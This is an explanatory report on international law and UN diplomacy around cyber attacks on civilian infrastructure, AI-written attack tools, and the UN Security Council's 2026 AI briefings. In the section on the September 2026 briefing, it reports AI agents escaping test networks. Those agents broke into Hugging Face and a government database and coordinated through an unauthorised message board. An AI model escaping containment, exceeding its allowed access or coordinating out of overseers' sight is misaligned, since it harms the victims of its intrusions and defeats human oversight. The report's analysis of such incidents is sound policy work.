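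In November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the countries expected to share methods for testing models before release, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The channel would carry prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either country's models. He did not say when it would open, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A later EconoTimes article, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu wrote in September that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen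 on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That phrase does not specify whether the guardrails cover hacking.

The channel would be most useful when neither government wanted the attack. If a criminal used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American waterworks, or an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese grid operator's network, an early warning could prevent a false accusation. The government sending the warning would have to admit an embarrassing failure, but it would have a strong reason to do so.

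Neither government is likely to report its own hackers, and the channel might not cover Volt Typhoon if its intrusions involve no AI model. Victims often won't know in the first hours whether the attacker used AI, so limiting the channel to attacks known to involve AI would exclude many of the incidents most likely to cause confusion. The planned military memorandum could matter more in a crisis over Guam, but only if officials in Beijing answer the phone.

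## What international law and UN norms say about attacks on civilian infrastructure

Suppose State A's intelligence officers use an AI model to write scripts that lock the staff out of the hypothetical waterworks and stop its pump, leaving a town in State B without running water for two days. Nobody dies, and the pump still works. Whether A has broken the law, and what B may do about it, depends mainly on the effects of the outage and whether the two states are at war, and little on who or what wrote the scripts.

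### When an outage counts as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires states to refrain from the threat or use of force against one another, but the Charter does not define force. Its drafters in 1945 had armies in mind and rejected a Brazilian proposal to include economic pressure. Lawyers usually apply the article to cyber operations by comparing effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as force. If a cyber operation burst a water main and injured people, most governments would probably compare the result to a small bomb. A two-day outage that caused no physical damage is harder to classify. France has said that such an operation could still count as force, depending on factors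 such as its target and who carried it out.

A breach of Article 2(4) does not automatically entitle the victim to use force in return. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, judged by their "scale and effects". In the court's view, sending armed bands across a border could meet this test, but merely giving weapons to rebels did not. A state could therefore suffer an unlawful use of force and have no right to respond with force. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. On that view, it could respond with force to a cyber attack on an American waterworks that amounted to a use of force but fell below the court's threshold.

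In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave examples of cyber operations that would count as a use of force: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. A two-day outage in one town would do far less harm than any of these. An outage that lasted weeks in a large city and closed its hospitals might count as a use of force, but no international court has applied the test for force to a cyber attack.

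Governments disagree about whether a cyber attack can count as an armed attack. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) is an automatic transcript of their discussion of the question in July 2026 at a new UN forum on cyber security. Cuba argued that a cyber operation is not an armed attack because it lacks the physical characteristics of a military one. Ukraine replied in effect that Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence, applies whatever means the attacker uses. In practice, victims have been cautious about treating cyber attacks as armed attacks. After hackers paralysed Albania's online government services in 2022, Albania blamed Iran and considered asking its NATO allies to treat the incident as an armed attack, but it cut diplomatic ties with Iran instead.

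### Unlawful acts short of force

Under the rule of non-intervention, a state may not coerce another over matters each state has the right to decide for itself, such as its foreign policy. If A stops the pump and offers to restart it once B drops an ally, A is plainly coercing B. If A makes no demand, it is less clear what it is trying to force B to do. New Zealand told the July meeting that states agree that coercive cyber operations break this rule, but do not agree on when an operation becomes coercive.

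Many governments think B does not have to show coercion, because A violated B's sovereignty by interfering with equipment on B's territory. The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state as unlawful. Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty underlies other rules but that no separate rule prohibits violating it in cyberspace. This dispute matters most for pre-positioning. Volt Typhoon's presence in American water companies' networks is unlawful under the African Union's position if China is responsible for it, even though the hackers never interfered with the pumps. It may well be lawful under Britain's position, as most spying is.

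To hold state A responsible for an attack by activists living there, state B has to show that A controlled them or failed to stop them. A state is responsible for a private group that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, which is hard to prove. The argument that A should have stopped them goes back to 1949, when the International Court of Justice ruled on mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. The court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. South Africa said in July that a state must take reasonable steps once someone notifies it of harmful activity. The duty is only to try to stop the activity, and Israel and New Zealand have doubted that it is binding for cyber operations at all.

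If state A launches a cyberattack on state B, B may always expel A's diplomats. To make A stop, B may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disabling A's hacking servers. Countermeasures must be proportionate and not involve force. If B has blamed the wrong state, its countermeasure is unlawful. A government that is only 60% sure who attacked it therefore takes a legal risk as well as a political one.

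### What changes in war

In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law (the law of war) governs hostile acts connected with the fighting, whichever side started it. If the hackers who attacked American waterworks in July 2026 acted in connection with the war between the United States and Iran, they had to obey this law even if no government directed them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps develop this law. Its *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) cites the International Criminal Court's prosecutors, who hold that anyone can commit a cyber-enabled war crime, whether or not they act for a warring party.

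Under the rule of distinction, a party to an armed conflict may attack only military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage. A town's waterworks is not normally a military objective, but it might become one if it also supplied cooling water to an arms factory. The rule of proportionality would then require the attacker to call off the attack if it expected the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The ICRC includes foreseeable indirect harm in this calculation, so the attacker would also have to consider the effects of cutting off water to the town's hospital.

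A must also take precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing the method that does the least harm to civilians. If an AI model wrote the tool, A's officers need to find out what it does before they use it. Releasing a worm that attacks every PLC of one type, in hospitals as well as arms factories, would be an indiscriminate attack if A could not limit its effects.

Most of these rules restrict "attacks", which Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, defines as acts of violence. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, finds increasing support for the view that a cyber operation is an attack if the attacker can expect it to injure people or damage objects. It remains disputed whether stopping a pump without damaging it counts as an attack. Israel requires physical damage, while the ICRC,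 where Zhou is a legal adviser, has long argued that disabling a system can be enough. The ICRC's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a town is just as short of water whether its pump has burned out or someone has locked the pump's controller. It would also classify as attacks many cyber operations that armed forces regard as a mild alternative to bombing, which helps explain why some governments resist it.

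For water, Article 54 of the Protocol avoids much of this argument. A warring party may not "attack, destroy, remove or render useless" things that civilians need to survive, including drinking water installations, if its purpose is to deny them the water. Locking a PLC makes a waterworks useless without breaking anything. But because the rule depends on purpose, A could say that it wanted to stop the arms factory and that the town's loss of water was a side effect. A would still have to comply with the rule of proportionality. The article has an exception for supplies that directly support military action, but A may not use it if civilians would be left with so little water that they would starve or have to leave.

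Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. A party may not attack one, even if it is a military objective, when the attack could release floodwater or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The exceptions are narrow. A nuclear station, for example, loses this protection only if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Article 56 does not cover refineries or chemical plants. The Saudi petrochemical complex whose safety system hackers reprogrammed in 2017 would therefore have had only the general protection of civilian sites, although a gas release there could have killed many people.

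The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol. Customary law binds all states and contains versions of most of these rules, but the ICRC's study of it found only a duty of "particular care" when attacking dams and nuclear stations. That leaves attackers much more room for judgement than Article 56 does.

### The UN norms on critical infrastructure

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the eleven UN norms of responsible state behaviour, which appear in paragraph 13 of their report. Four of them apply most directly to the waterworks.

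| Item | What a state should do | In the waterworks case |
|---|---|---|
| c | Not knowingly allow others to use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts | A acts against activists on its territory once it knows about them |
| f | Not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its legal obligations, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public | A's officers leave the pump alone |
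| g | Take appropriate measures to protect its own critical infrastructure | B gets the controller off the open internet |
| h | Respond to appropriate requests for help from a state under attack, and to requests to curb malicious activity coming from its own territory | A third state shuts down a server that the attackers rented there |

The UN norms are voluntary, and UNIDIR calls them commitments to distinguish them from legal obligations. It also notes that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so a government could leave village water systems off the list.

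Item f is weaker than it appears because a state can read the words "contrary to its obligations under international law" as prohibiting only what is already illegal. It does cover impaired service, so B does not have to prove that anything broke. But it does not clearly cover pre-positioning, since hidden access impairs nothing until someone uses it. Items g and h are more practical for a small utility because they do not require proof of who the attacker was.

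On 23 December 2015, the day hackers cut off power in western Ukraine, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. States reaffirmed them in 2021 in two UN reports, one of which added guidance on how to follow each norm. They did so again in July 2025 in the final report of a working group open to all UN members.

### From a working group to a permanent forum

The UN's Open-Ended Working Group on cybersecurity, which had met since 2021, adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. According to Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, the main result was an agreement to set up the UN's first permanent body on the subject. Governments had previously spent much of their time arguing about what should follow each temporary group. To reach consensus, the group left explicit language on humanitarian law out of the report, an omission that Switzerland, speaking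 for 33 states in July 2026, called especially regrettable.

The Global Mechanism inherited both the norms and the disagreements about them. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a plenary meeting in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block one. Two thematic groups are meant to discuss practical problems between plenaries. One deals with capacity building, or helping states acquire the skills and institutions they lack. The other covers new threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

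The Mechanism has so far dealt mostly with procedure. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full plenary from 20 to 24 July, chaired by Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. States adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and López confirmed four diplomats to run the thematic groups, whose appointment had been contentious. Individual governments also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give a reason. EU Cyber Direct complains that many of these were operators and researchers who know the systems being discussed. The Mechanism will be less useful for protecting services such as waterworks if it excludes the people who investigate attacks on them.

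The transcript of the plenary's closing meeting records 324 statements over the week. López asked delegations to be flexible, because the thematic groups had no earlier model to follow and consensus could not become "an endless negotiation over every word". The groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December.

The Mechanism has not agreed on any rules about AI. Its starting point is the working group's final report, which noted that AI had made malicious cyber activity easier and that governments should pay attention to the security of AI systems and their training data. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize AI threats, while the United States and Israel considered detailed discussion of AI to be outside the mandates of both the working group and the Mechanism. Since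 either country can withhold consensus, their objection could limit the Mechanism to general remarks about AI.

There are some opportunities to link the UN's debates on cybersecurity and AI. In July, Thailand proposed that the capacity-building group prioritize AI and operational technology security. López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time that month, so the same diplomat hears both debates. EU Cyber Direct warns that they may still proceed without influencing each other.

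### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is binding on the states that ratify it, but it deals with criminals, not the conduct of states. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024 after a Russian initiative, and it opened for signature in October 2025. By July 2026, it had 78 signatories, according to Russia. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

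The convention requires states to make it a crime to break into computer systems or seriously interfere with them, and to help one another collect electronic evidence and extradite suspects. If the activists who stopped the pump lived in a country that had ratified it, B could ask that country to preserve the server's records before someone deleted them. The country could refuse to extradite its own citizens, but it would then have to refer the case to its own prosecutors. The convention wouldn't help much if that country's government had encouraged the attack.

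The convention also covers people who make or distribute hacking tools designed or adapted primarily to commit such crimes, if they intend the tools to be used that way. A script that an AI model wrote to lock controllers might qualify. A general-purpose AI model would not, even if criminals used it every day, but a copy retrained specifically for break-ins could.

### Does AI leave a gap in the law?

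Using AI to write the tools for an attack does not seem to change how international law applies to it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. The UN Charter and the UN norms do not mention particular technologies. A person who has a model write a script, chooses a waterworks as the target and runs the script has done the same thing as someone who wrote it by hand.

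In *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), its statement to the July meeting, the ICRC affirmed that humanitarian law covers operations involving AI. But it asked states to consider whether the law gives enough protection against increasingly autonomous operations "or whether additional limits are needed".

Suppose State A's officers tell an AI agent only to map a waterworks' network, and the agent stops a pump while checking whether it has control. A state is responsible for what its officers do even when they exceed their orders, so it would be odd for A to avoid responsibility because software its officers launched exceeded its instructions. But responsibility matters only if A has broken a rule, and some rules depend on what A intended.

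| Rule | Does the unintended outage break it? |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Probably, for states that accept it as a separate rule |
| Non-intervention | Probably not, since A was not trying to coerce B |
| Armed attack (Article 51) | Disputed, and this outage is too mild anyway |
| Care to spare civilians in war | Yes, if A skipped feasible checks before launching the agent |
| Water supplies (Article 54) | No, since A did not aim to deny anyone water |
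| Norm f | Unclear, because "intentionally" may apply only to damage and not to impaired service |
| Cybercrime convention | Not the outage, though the officers did intend the break-in |

The entry on armed attack is disputed partly because of a 2003 International Court of Justice judgment on clashes between the United States and Iran in the Persian Gulf. The court considered whether Iran had aimed a missile and mines specifically at American ships. If that reasoning extends to software, a state might have no right of self-defence against a disaster that an AI agent caused by mistake.

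This gives governments a new excuse. A could stop the pump deliberately and then say that its agent had gone too far, and B would struggle to disprove this without A's instructions to the agent. States could close much of the gap by agreeing that releasing a poorly tested agent into another country's control systems is itself unlawful. B would then have to prove only that A had launched the agent without testing it properly, which is still difficult but easier than proving what A's officers intended.

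The gap is wider for companies that develop AI models, because international law places few duties on companies directly. If attackers use a hosted model, the developer's home state could be expected to act under item c once it knows. If they download an open-weight model and run it in another country, the attack does not come from the developer's home state. A state is responsible for helping another state break the law only if it knows what it is assisting, so allowing a company to publish a general-purpose model would hardly count as such help. National liability laws might reach the company, but they differ between countries.

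In war, companies also risk physical attack. The ICRC warns that a technology company's equipment can become a military objective when armed forces use it. A data centre that runs A's attack agents could lose its protection even if it also hosts a hospital's records. The ICRC wants states to separate military from civilian computing where feasible.

More precise rules will not help if states ignore them. Russia helped write the UN norms in 2015, and the US government attributed that December's blackout in Ukraine to Russian state actors. Malawi told the July meeting that the biggest gap was between legal consensus and practical implementation. Malawi's point is persuasive for the crude attacks of 2026, which break existing rules under almost any interpretation if a state was behind them. It is less persuasive for attacks by AI agents, because states have not yet agreed on how the rules about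 intent apply to those agents.

### The dispute over a binding treaty

Russia argues that voluntary norms are clearly insufficient, and that only treaty obligations can ensure that every state complies and interprets the rules the same way. It has proposed a UN convention on international information security, which China considers a good basis for talks. Iran argues that states would not have needed to negotiate the cybercrime convention if existing law had been enough. It adds that the Mechanism's mandate expressly allows for new binding obligations, so governments cannot put off the question forever.

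Cuba fears that automatically applying humanitarian law to cyberspace would help militarise it. A powerful state could then call a hacking incident an armed attack, invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter and respond with force, although no impartial body exists to determine who was responsible. This fear is reasonable because the evidence in such cases can be weak. But the right to use force comes from the Charter. As Brazil and Ireland pointed out, humanitarian law limits how the parties fight, whether or not either had the right to use force.

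More than 100 states have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, alone or through a regional group. South Korea considers existing law sufficient and wants governments to concentrate on applying it. Ireland sees gaps in states' shared understanding of the law but no significant gaps in the law itself, so it considers a treaty premature. Israel also opposes a treaty, but cautions that rules made for land or sea may not transfer directly to cyberspace, where data crosses borders instantly. France says the strongest supporters of a new treaty are violating existing law, an obvious reference to Russia's war in Ukraine.

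Some governments take neither side. Brazil sees no contradiction between applying current law and adding binding rules later. Kiribati, which had a three-person delegation in July, wants to build legal expertise before it discusses new obligations. It had spent three years negotiating the cybercrime convention, and at the end, it said, "our networks at home were not one day better defended".

Kiribati's objection may be the strongest, because it does not depend on anyone's good faith. A treaty banning attacks on waterworks would make the rule clearer, but compliance would be very hard to verify, since inspectors can count missiles but not stolen passwords. A state that was attacked would also have to show who was responsible. Russia wants states to accept a rule that any state accusing another of a cyber attack must provide evidence. This could discourage false accusations, but it would also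 protect a guilty state whenever the best evidence was secret intelligence.

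## How the matter reached the UN Security Council, and what the Council can do

A government whose waterworks are attacked can complain to the Security Council without waiting for a new treaty. The UN Charter gives the Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and each of them can veto most of its decisions. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can issue orders that bind every UN member. It has discussed cyber attacks and AI many times but has never issued a binding order devoted to either.

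### Two subjects that arrived separately

Estonia, Britain and the United States first raised a cyber attack in the Council at a closed meeting in March 2020. They blamed Russian military intelligence for disrupting websites and television stations in Georgia. That August, Indonesia hosted an informal discussion of cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. These informal sessions, called Arria-formula meetings, do not lead to decisions.

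The Council held its first formal meeting on cyber security on 29 June 2021, seven weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack and two weeks after President Biden gave President Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that he wanted hackers to leave alone. Two years later, the Council took up AI as a separate subject. Since then it has discussed AI or cyber security at least once a year.

| Meeting | Presidency | Subject | Invited speakers |
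|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Estonia | Cyber security | The UN's disarmament chief |
| July 2023 | Britain | AI | The Secretary-General, a co-founder of Anthropic, a Chinese AI researcher |
| June 2024 | South Korea | Cyber security | The Secretary-General, the head of a cyber security charity, a law professor |
| December 2024 | United States | AI | The Secretary-General, Meta's chief AI scientist, a Stanford professor |
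| September 2025 | South Korea | AI | The Secretary-General, two AI researchers |
| September 2026 | France | Risks of the most advanced AI | An AI researcher, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face |

Council members take turns holding the presidency for a month, and each can use it to organise an event on a subject it cares about. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes that month's AI meeting as the "signature event" of South Korea's presidency. Such events draw attention easily because nobody has to agree on a text, but they are a poor way to secure follow-up because the next month's president usually has other interests.

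Nobody in the last column runs a power grid or a waterworks. The closest was the president of the American hospital chain Ascension, who told a Council meeting on ransomware in hospitals in November 2024 about an attack that had cut his staff off from patients' records.

### What members said about infrastructure before 2026

At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same meeting that AI-enabled cyber attacks were already hitting critical infrastructure. The best-documented case at a utility, in Monterrey, happened two and a half years later.

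Infrastructure got far more attention in the cyber debate of June 2024. The United Nations' meeting summary, *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet*, records almost 70 speakers, many of whom described attacks on their own countries. Costa Rica said it still felt the effects of the ransomware that disrupted its health care and social security in 2022. Ukraine accused Russia, Albania accused groups linked to Iran, and Iran complained of attacks on its nuclear sites and industry. Stéphane Duguin, head of the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss charity, had traced 3,225 campaigns against 24 kinds of critical infrastructure since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. About 70% of the attacks affected organisations in countries that were not at war.

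Some of the figures in that debate were less useful. One speaker said Kenya had recorded 860 million cyber attacks on its critical information infrastructure in 2023. That is about 27 a second, so nearly all must have been automated probes of the kind any computer on the internet receives.

Speakers in the debate raised AI as something that made an existing problem worse. Guterres said AI-enabled operations were "multiplying the threat", and Duguin worried that attackers might automate part of an attack. Both thought the Council should do more about cyber security. Russia disagreed, saying that states had no shared understanding of which malicious acts could directly threaten international peace, and that a discussion in the Council excluded every country without a seat. Egypt did not want the Council to make rules on behalf of all UN members, and Brazil preferred to hold the discussion in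 the General Assembly. Austria replied that the Council deals with how states behave, which includes cyber operations.

The United States chaired the next AI meeting, in December 2024. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) reports that speakers listed AI-enabled cyber attacks among the dangers, along with autonomous weapons and growing inequality between countries.

In September 2025, Guterres gave the Council the warning that people have quoted most often since: "AI-enabled cyber attacks can disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure in minutes" (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). At most, this is true of the last step of an attack. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine took nine months to prepare. Guterres then set out four priorities for governments, none of which dealt with the danger to infrastructure: human control over the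 use of force, regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI skills.

Most of the other speakers that day had different concerns. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who is among the most cited in the field, mentioned cyber attacks in a single clause and spent more time on the possibility of people losing control of AI. Several African leaders feared dependence on foreign technology. Poland's president was an exception. He said his country had confirmed more than 100,000 cyber incidents in 2024. He blamed Russia for most of the hostile activity and suggested that AI could serve as a "shield".

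The United States had convened the Council on the same subject nine months earlier, but its position had since changed along with its president. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* quotes the American representative as saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement in which they described AI as an enabler of cyber threats and committed to keep monitoring its effects on the Council's work. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, welcomed that the statement took no position on who should govern AI, because this left room for further discussion. It also meant that the statement required very little of anyone, but the other eleven Council members still did not join it.

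### The setting of the September 2026 briefing

During the summer of 2026, several AI agents got out of the simulated networks in which their developers were testing them and broke into real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. It also reports an earlier OpenAI incident in May and four in which Anthropic's models reached outsiders' systems. A scientific panel set up by the UN found that the agents in the Hugging Face case had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database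 in June. None of the victims named here supplies power or water, but an agent that leaves a test network by mistake could reach a utility in another country, whose government would not know that it was a mistake.

### France's case and the four speeches

France called the meeting for 23 September, during the week when heads of government gather in New York, and its foreign minister chaired it. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives many more people access to dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The argument relies on a precedent from 2004, when the Council treated the spread of dangerous knowledge and materials as its business by ordering all states to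 keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

The evidence on cyber attacks only partly supports France's premise, because AI models have spread the skills needed to hack office networks much further than the knowledge needed to wreck a particular plant.

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, spoke first. He warned of catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and the loss of control over AI systems. He said the agents in the summer's incidents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged a common suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying "the race is not a law of nature". He asked governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident,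 share reports of incidents and promote designs that are safe from the start.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe and under human control. He also wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and a quick way to report and classify incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports another proposal for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another of new weaknesses.

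Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, speaking by video, said AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. He singled out the dangers of misuse, with biological weapons as his example, and loss of control. He suggested that states begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would also need ways to check one another's compliance, shared tests for models and a system for notifying others of serious incidents.

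Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was the only one of the four whose company had been attacked in the case everyone was discussing. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. His staff had used a Chinese model because comparable American ones restricted more of what they could ask. Until then, the complaint that refusals hinder defenders had been mostly theoretical. Delangue thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and the rest. He wanted companies to publish, after an incident, full records of what their agents did, and he wanted more use of open-source AI. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so he would gain from the second proposal, though the Chinese model had plainly helped him.

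### How governments replied

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That same week, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so the United States evidently objects more to the UN running such cooperation than to cooperation itself.

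The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". China also wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. These positions suit China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models and whose government already supervises those companies closely.

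Russia agreed that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. It said any international dialogue should take place between governments and proceed by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency. On that view, the heads of three companies were the wrong people to consult. Britain's foreign secretary, by contrast, said the benefits of AI would come only with regulation, and that governments must make the companies more transparent. The News International reports that Liberia considered any technology that affects war and sovereignty to be "squarely within the purview of the Council", and did not want members to wait for a disaster before acting.

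Gold (2026) concluded in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the Trump administration and its allies were alone in wanting AI to accelerate without government rules. That seems right about rules in general, but the United States was not alone on the narrower question of a role for the Council. Russia also wanted decisions to stay with national governments, and it had opposed involving the Council in cyber security two years earlier.

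### How much of it concerned infrastructure

Very little of the meeting was about power or water systems. Stanciuc, citing Security Council Report, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The common theme of the speeches was loss of control. Altman's channel for warnings was the only reported proposal from the four speakers that mentioned operators of critical infrastructure. France's remarks on cyber expertise and Bengio's on misuse also covered attacks on infrastructure, but only as part of broader categories.

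This seems odd at first, because the attacks on American waterworks were two months old and five American agencies had warned about AI-written tools for industrial controllers only five weeks before. The reason may be partly diplomatic. An AI agent that escapes from a test does not belong to a hostile state, so ambassadors can deplore it together. Anyone who discusses a stopped pump or a blackout soon has to say who caused it, and in June 2024 that had led to a round of accusations.

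The emphasis disadvantages utilities, because the two problems call for different measures. Testing models before release and containing agents properly would reduce the risk of another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but neither would have protected a controller in Minnesota that was online with a weak password. An incident-reporting system could help with both problems if it accepted reports from utilities and AI companies and did not require victims to know whether the attacker had used AI.

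### The Council's powers

Holding a meeting is the easiest thing the Council can do. Decisions about procedure, including whether to discuss something, need nine votes out of fifteen, and no permanent member can veto them. In January 2022, for example, Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops on Ukraine's border and lost the vote by ten to two. State B could therefore get a public meeting about its waterworks even if state A were a permanent member. Other governments would see the evidence, and A would have to answer it or be seen to stay silent.

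The Council can also issue a statement in its president's name, but all fifteen members have to accept the wording. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Two resolutions that the Council has already passed unanimously address parts of the problem, though neither imposes penalties. Resolution 2341 (2017), which Ukraine proposed after the two blackouts, calls on states to protect critical infrastructure against terrorists and lists cyber security among the means. Resolution 2573 (2021) condemns attacks in armed conflict on things that civilians need to survive, such as water installations.

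The Council can go further under Chapter VII of the Charter. It first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose measures such as travel bans, asset freezes or trade restrictions under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. All UN members must carry out the measures it orders.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so Council members use their political judgement to decide what counts as one. They have interpreted the term broadly. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although it involved no attack. A state whose waterworks was hit would therefore not have to prove that the outage amounted to a use of force or an armed attack, the requirements that make self-defence hard to invoke. The Council could also act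 without an identified culprit by ordering all states to criminalise certain conduct, as it did with terrorist financing in 2001. Sanctions would still require attribution, because the Council cannot freeze the assets of an unknown hacker.

North Korea is the best example of what the Council can do about cyber attacks when its members agree. The Council imposed sanctions on the country in response to nuclear and missile tests, but the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions also investigated some 60 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. The panel reported that cyber crime paid for about 40% of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which left the sanctions in place without the panel to check whether they worked.

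The veto would matter even more in the cases of sabotage and pre-positioning that have caused the most concern.

| Case | Who is blamed or suspected | Who might veto sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | The United States and Israel | The United States |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Russia | Russia |
| Volt Typhoon | China | China |
| Poland, 2025 | Russia, by some analysts' account | Russia |
| American waterworks, 2026 | Groups linked to Iran | Perhaps Russia or China |
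| Monterrey, 2026 | Nobody knows | Nobody, but there is no one to sanction |

The Charter requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, so the member may vote on sanctions against itself. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of every veto, which embarrasses the state that cast it but does not reverse the result. The countries with the most capable hackers, or with an ally among the five permanent members, are therefore the least likely to face Chapter VII measures. The Council can still use Chapter VII against a criminal or terrorist group that no permanent member wants to protect, and AI may make such groups more dangerous.

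### What the Council lacks

The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the Council as aware of AI but not organised to deal with it, and names five gaps. To help judge these gaps, suppose B tells the Council that A used an AI agent to shut down B's waterworks.

The ambassadors could invite an expert for an afternoon, but they would have no regular adviser to examine the agent's records and tell them whether B's account is plausible. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, but the Center points out that the Council has no systematic way to draw on such work. The second gap is that the Council considers AI only unevenly in its files on particular countries and conflicts. If B were already on the agenda because of a war, the attack could go into the regular report on that war. This gap would probably be the easiest of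 the five to fix, since fixing it requires no new body and no general agreement about AI.

The third gap, attribution, is harder to close. The Council's existing mechanisms were built for identifiable attackers and work poorly when responsibility is disputed. "There cannot be de-escalation without attribution," Duguin told the Council in 2024. A panel of experts like the one for North Korea could gather evidence, but a permanent member could block its creation, or block its renewal, as Russia did with the North Korea panel.

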